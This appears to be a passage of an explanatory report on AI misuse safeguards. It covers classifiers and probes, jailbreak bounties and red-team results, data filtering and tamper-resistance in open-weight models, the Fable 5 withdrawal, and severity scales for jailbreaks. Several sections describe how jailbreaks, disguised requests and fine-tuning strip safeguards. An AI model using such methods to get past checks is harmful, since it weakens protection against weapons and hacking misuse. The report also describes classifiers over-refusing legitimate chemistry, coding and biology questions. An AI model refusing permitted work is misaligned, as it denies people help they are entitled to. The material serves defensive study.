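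The team then built a version that needed less computing and had a longer list of permitted topics, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running them increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

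Those figures are for rules that cover only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules covering the prototype's wider range of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. Blocking more subjects is therefore likely to produce more false positives.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

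The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses those people found. Still, a few days of public effort were enough to defeat a system that had blocked over 95% of automated attacks.

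### A cheaper system in 2026

Attackers had meanwhile found ways to disguise requests and answers so that the separate classifiers didn't recognise them. The disguises made the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

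To make harmful content harder to disguise, Cunningham and colleagues had a single classifier read the request and the answer together. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. They saved the most compute by putting a probe in front of the classifier. A probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

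The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The average works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage only checks the topic, such as whether a conversation is about biology.

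Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A "high-risk" jailbreak in the table is one that answered at least six of their eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
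| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 24% for the old pair.

The evidence that the final system reduces refusals is modest. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

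It is also hard to be sure that the final system is more robust, because high-risk jailbreaks are so rare. Testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Bounty participants also found none for the two-stage design without a probe, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore only modest evidence that a system is secure.

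### Why most alarms are false

As with membership tests, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that a developer receives a million requests, ten of which are harmful, and that its classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag

10 + 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,010

requests, of which only about one in 500 is harmful. The table repeats the calculation for the rates at which Anthropic's probe passes requests on and its complete 2026 system refuses them, treating both as false-positive rates.

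| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (probe alone) | 55,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% (complete system) | 500 | 2% |

The first row shows why screening in stages works. The second classifier clears nearly all of the probe's false alarms before the user notices anything, so they add only some computing.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a developer can't sensibly ban someone over a single flag. Several flags on one account are much better evidence of misuse. If an honest customer sends 100 requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more false alarms is about one in 6,000.

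In practice, however, false alarms aren't independent. They fall mostly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subject, so a chemist may set off the classifier every day. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. An average refusal rate can therefore look negligible even if people in some professions can barely use the model.

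A model that refused everything would get the highest score on a safety test that counted only refusals. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects, then averages the two results, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

A classifier with a safety margin blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 a much larger margin than at any earlier launch. It knew the false positives would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which unblocks only the requests in the margin, and those are probably harmless.

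Users lost some ordinary help with programming and security because the classifiers block many requests to find flaws in programs, no matter who asks. After Amazon researchers found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as in cases of suspected distillation.

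I think the new classifier probably wasn't worth it if we consider only the technique it was built to stop. Anthropic says several weaker models, including one from another company that anyone can download, could find the same flaws. Its announcement includes no figure for how many harmless requests the margin or the new classifier blocks, so outsiders can't properly judge the harm to legitimate use.

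Achieving the margin also took staff time. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

### What outside testers have found

Developers choose how to test their own safeguards, so outside results are especially useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had examined. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

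The same report gives the best-known evidence that safeguards have improved. On one model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On another model, released six months later, finding a jailbreak required a new technique and more than seven hours of expert time, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

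This comparison covers only two models, which the institute doesn't name, and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, attributes the gains to investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models. In a public competition that the institute helped run, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

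By spring 2026, cybersecurity safeguards also took hours to defeat. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

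FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures robustness in dollars. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks on four leading models, using 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations that experts had guided. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results:

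| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | Over $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, and aren't market prices. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because the testers never found a universal jailbreak for either model. The gap between the models matters more than the exact amounts, because every technique in the test belongs to a known class that some developers' defences already stop.

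The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so the two zeros are weak evidence of how a model would hold up against a patient expert. For example, FAR.AI's method found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while the British team found one in six hours. OpenAI's later updates may explain part of the difference, but a test with fixed attacks can easily miss weaknesses that a person would find by trial and error.

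More recent results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and over 99% against Neon. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, which describe the cost of finding a method that works repeatedly.

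### Repairing what testers find

Finding a jailbreak can take hours, but anyone who learns of it may be able to reuse it in minutes. Developers therefore have to repair known weaknesses quickly.

The British red team shares its results with the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a new HackerOne programme for people who find possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

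Bounties are cheap for the amount of testing they attract. The first programme cost Anthropic about $20 per hour of testing, based on Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of 4,720 hours. But the money goes mainly to people willing to report what they find. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more elsewhere, has little reason to take part.

If developers don't fix a jailbreak promptly, it can keep working on their next model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also by FAR.AI, reported in May 2026 that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

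### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. This supports the objection that defences look strong only until attackers adapt to them.

Anthropic largely accepts this. It considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and aims instead to make jailbreaks costly to produce and to find the serious ones before criminals do. A safeguard that fails sometimes can still be worth having, because a complicated project needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is

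0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Sharma and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration. An attacker can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, and a universal jailbreak would remove the obstacle at every step at once.

Slow attacks are also easier to detect. The one high-risk jailbreak that testers found for Anthropic's 2026 system took 30 hours. At the testers' average of about 114 attempts per hour, an attacker would send over 3,400 requests in that time, and many would probably trigger the classifiers. If the attacker used a single account on a real service, the developer could suspend it long before then.

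The argument about cost is weaker against well-funded attackers. Even if $14,000 were the true price of a jailbreak, a state or a large criminal group could easily afford it. The argument is also weaker when another capable model has poor safeguards. FAR.AI warns that attackers can try different models, as a research platform did in one of Anthropic's biology cases.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a more limited case for strong safeguards, arguing that they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection. Until then, good safeguards on the leading models can keep that ability from becoming cheap and widely available to criminals. During the delay, security teams can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and governments can prepare.

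## Can safeguards survive when anyone can download the model?

Classifiers, account monitoring and bans depend on the developer running the model, so they no longer apply once people run an open-weight model on their own computers. A company that hosts the model can still screen its customers, but anyone it turns away can rent a computer and run the same model there.

The developer also can't recall the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused it to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

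Once someone downloads a model, the only safeguards that remain are those trained into its weights. Casper and colleagues conclude from many earlier experiments that further training can remove refusals with little computation, often within a few dozen steps. They also report that people outside the laboratory have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

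Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that last longer. One approach is to leave hazardous material out of pretraining, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge even without refusals. Another is to train the model so that later tampering is less effective.

### Leaving hazardous material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons. To build the filter, they used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents. The filter accepted any document with fewer than two of these terms without further review, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining data.

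The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document, including many harmless ones. During the last stage of training, a milder version rechecked the flagged documents with a small classifier and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The team tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their abilities in unrelated subjects didn't measurably suffer.

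O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

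Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing material. The filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the text without the model. But a novice may need help understanding a technical paper, and a filtered model might still be able to help.

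A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous topics. Adding it stopped the filtered models from using the text supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences worked when the team also trained the model further.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose training data had not been cut this way. Anthropic had more success with a classifier that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining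 Data Filtering*, report that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities.

Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its data. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

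### Filtered protein models

Filtering is especially important for specialised biology models. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model predicts missing words. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of biological AI models other than large language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their models' weights.

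In October 2026 the institute published a test of how long this protection lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. The effect grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models learned more from the viral data. But most of the loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

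Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79. At the same rates, it would cost about $14 for a model with 650 million parameters and little more than $1 for one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, and don't claim to know how much that ability would help someone cause harm.

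They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. That would pay for a training run as long as the longest one O'Brien and colleagues tried, which only partly undid the filtering. Full recovery might cost more, but even several times as much would not deter a serious attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap, and expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable training text. The data sets and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. That obstacle is much weaker for the protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. A filter may therefore last longer if the missing data is hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for restricting data, because a model trained without certain viral families learned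 little about them from other families.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to stop later training from bringing it out. The best-known method, TAR, simulates tampering during safety training and adjusts the weights to withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR in 2024, described it as the first method to remain robust under the paper's own demanding tests.

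Papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best withstood only several hundred training steps in tests by people other than their developers.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other teams had specially defended. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. These attacks still made every model give harmful answers that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

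TAR reduced the worst score on Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also made the model far less capable before anyone attacked it. The defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might be useful for honest customers, who can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to remove them. Tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were less extensive, but those models were about as easy to tamper with.

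### Openness and effort

An open-weight model can also have weak safeguards because its developer put little work into them. *Security Stress Test* reports that in FAR.AI's May 2026 test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. The attacks took 15 minutes to two and a half hours of an attacker's time, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

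FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own API and changed no weights. DeepSeek could have screened that traffic with classifiers, as developers of closed models do, and trained the model to resist the jailbreak already shared for its predecessor. The result therefore reflects DeepSeek's lack of effort more than the model's openness. Closed models also vary, and the estimated cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among the four in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Openness makes weak safeguards harder to correct, because people who have downloaded the weights keep the flawed version even if the developer releases a better one.

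Other open-weight developers have done better on some tests. On public benchmarks run by the cloud company Ubicloud, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 98 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84. But a model can score well on a general benchmark and still have a serious gap in one subject, such as dangerous biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them.

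Refusal scores also measure only the model as released. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing might. The modified model was still weaker overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged unable to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In biology, the modified model was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

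OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough for outsiders to question the decision. Few other developers publish that much. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that Meta generally didn't publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

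### The argument over releasing weights

Supporters of open weights emphasise their value for research. Outsiders could study memorisation closely because they had the weights and training data of models such as Pythia, and DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Companies can also use open models instead of relying on a few large suppliers, and can adapt them without asking permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

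Open models can also help researchers when closed models refuse their legitimate questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about a laboratory method for removing human cells from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. The result comes from one question and one grader, but it illustrates how strict classifiers can block legitimate questions, a problem that a test of harmful requests would miss.

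The main argument against release is that nobody can reverse it. A closed developer that underestimates a danger can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but an open-weight developer has to anticipate years of use, including with training methods and search tools that don't exist yet. The people harmed may also be different from those who benefit, as when offenders use modified models to create images of children.

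OpenAI's comparison with existing open models is a partial answer, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest release, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer watches how a limited group uses a model before publishing the weights. This can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them, but it can't undo a mistake discovered after the full release.

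### How much time closed models buy

Restrictions on a closed model have less effect once people can download an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. In December 2026, Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models.

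Fable 5 was released in June 2026. If AISI's range holds, an open-weight model should match its cybersecurity abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. Fable 5's safeguards would then have given defenders four to seven months to find and repair flaws with the model's help. Distillation could shorten that period by helping other developers catch up.

Half a year is enough time to fix a lot of software, but not to prepare for most biological threats. Thorough filtering of training data could lengthen the delay in biology, because an open-weight model could then match a closed one in general ability and still lack the dangerous knowledge. This would only work if attackers couldn't reverse the filtering with public data and $100 of computing.

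## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models after learning of a single jailbreak. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common standard for judging this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release |
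| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns officials that users can get around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
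| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Two accounts of the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had written a report on the jailbreak, and Amazon's Andy Jassy warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Jassy may not have acted on his own initiative. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback.

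Their account relies mainly on anonymous officials, who describe a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials now doubted Anthropic's assurances that the model was safe. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also complained that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust. The administration therefore objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the jailbreak.

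Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern. Until then, the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It found that other public models could identify the same software flaws without being jailbroken.

Anthropic published fuller tests on 30 June. Three weaker models found all the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated an attack using one of the flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker practically nothing new.

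Anthropic's first statement did not mention the attack code. The company described the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its list of what Fable 5 should block includes writing code to exploit flaws. Amazon's technique therefore seems to have unblocked something more sensitive than Anthropic's description suggests, even if a weaker model would have done it too.

### Did a narrow jailbreak justify withdrawal?

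Anthropic argues against applying this standard to everyone, saying it would essentially halt new releases because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute had managed to jailbreak every system it had examined, which supports the claim about safeguards.

The government's best argument is that it had to act before it knew the extent of the problem. A narrow jailbreak found within two days of release could have been the first sign of a broader one, which might have exposed Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's servers can also be reversed, as the events of 1 July showed.

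This argument supports a short pause for testing better than it supports the government's order. The export controls barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but an American criminal could have used the same technique. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A company will also struggle to fix a weakness quickly if the order doesn't describe it. On the public evidence, withdrawal was out of proportion to the danger, though officials may have had information they didn't publish.

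The return of the models doesn't settle the argument either, because Anthropic had by then added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The government could therefore lift the controls without conceding that it had been wrong. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

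### Four criteria for severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A grader scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
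| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, and the finder keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

The first two criteria measure what the attacker gets, and the last two measure how soon that could become a real problem. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak that only a prompting expert can operate might still turn that person into a capable hacker.

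The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding makes sense on such a scale. If every extra point multiplies the danger by a factor *r*, then

danger ∝ *r*^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

so adding points is the same as multiplying the factors that make a jailbreak dangerous.

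A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower.

### Scoring two invented cases

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all four criteria run from 0 to 4.

In the first case, a jailbreak has spread on social media. It gets a model to find many common types of website flaw on the first try, but free scanning software finds the same flaws. In the second, a team of specialists takes months to develop a jailbreak and reports it only to the model's developer. The jailbreak works on one target, where the model finds a critical, previously unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use.

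| | Public jailbreak, common flaws | Confidential jailbreak, hospital flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 5 |

The hospital jailbreak is clearly more worrying, but the public one has more than twice its total. The zero-gain rule corrects this by putting the public jailbreak at CJS-0. But the result then depends heavily on one judgement. If a grader decides that the model saves beginners a little time compared with a scanner, the capability gain rises to 1 and the total to 12. The public jailbreak then ranks at least as high as the hospital one, wherever the boundaries between levels are set.

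A grader can still rate the second case higher, and Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of when to do so. But the ranking then depends on the grader's discretion, which the four scores were supposed to reduce.

Amazon's jailbreak would score CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything in its report. An official who doubted Anthropic's tests would give it a higher score. Capability gain is the most important criterion and the hardest to judge quickly, because someone has to run the same tasks on other models.

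Severity also changes over time, so a severity score needs a date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many programs use to keep records. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A jailbreak's severity score can also fall when a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because the jailbreak then adds less to what attackers can already do. The lower score fairly reflects the added danger, but it gives the developer less reason to fix its own model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI launched a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its July leaderboard to counter this. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use.

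### From a draft to an industry proposal

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to the Forum's timeline. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria.

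The Forum's backing matters because OpenAI and Meta were not among the companies Anthropic named as partners in its draft. But the scale was still a proposal in November, and Forum members aren't committed to using it. A shared scale also leaves open who does the scoring. Developers would still have a reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models if they did the grading themselves.

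### What software security does differently

Anthropic explicitly modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Security teams use CVSS to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay constant, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score years after its discovery.

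Severity alone is a poor guide to which software flaw to fix first, because attackers never exploit most flaws. Many teams also consult a separate estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood in one score. A single score is convenient for a minister or a journalist, but it doesn't show whether a jailbreak scores high because the harm would be great or because the technique is easy to find.

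Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it a few months to fix the problem and then publishes, so no single company can keep the finding secret indefinitely. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT did the same. When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes among companies since 1988.

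Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this system hardly exists for jailbreaks. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but many of their examples come from the companies' published rules. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted onto a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

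Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. His email included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much closer to the software model. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the June crisis, and note that Anthropic has no similar programme for biological weapons.

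One proposal is for an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them on a common scale, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released a first part of such a system, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI models to the CERT Coordination Center but can't make a developer respond.

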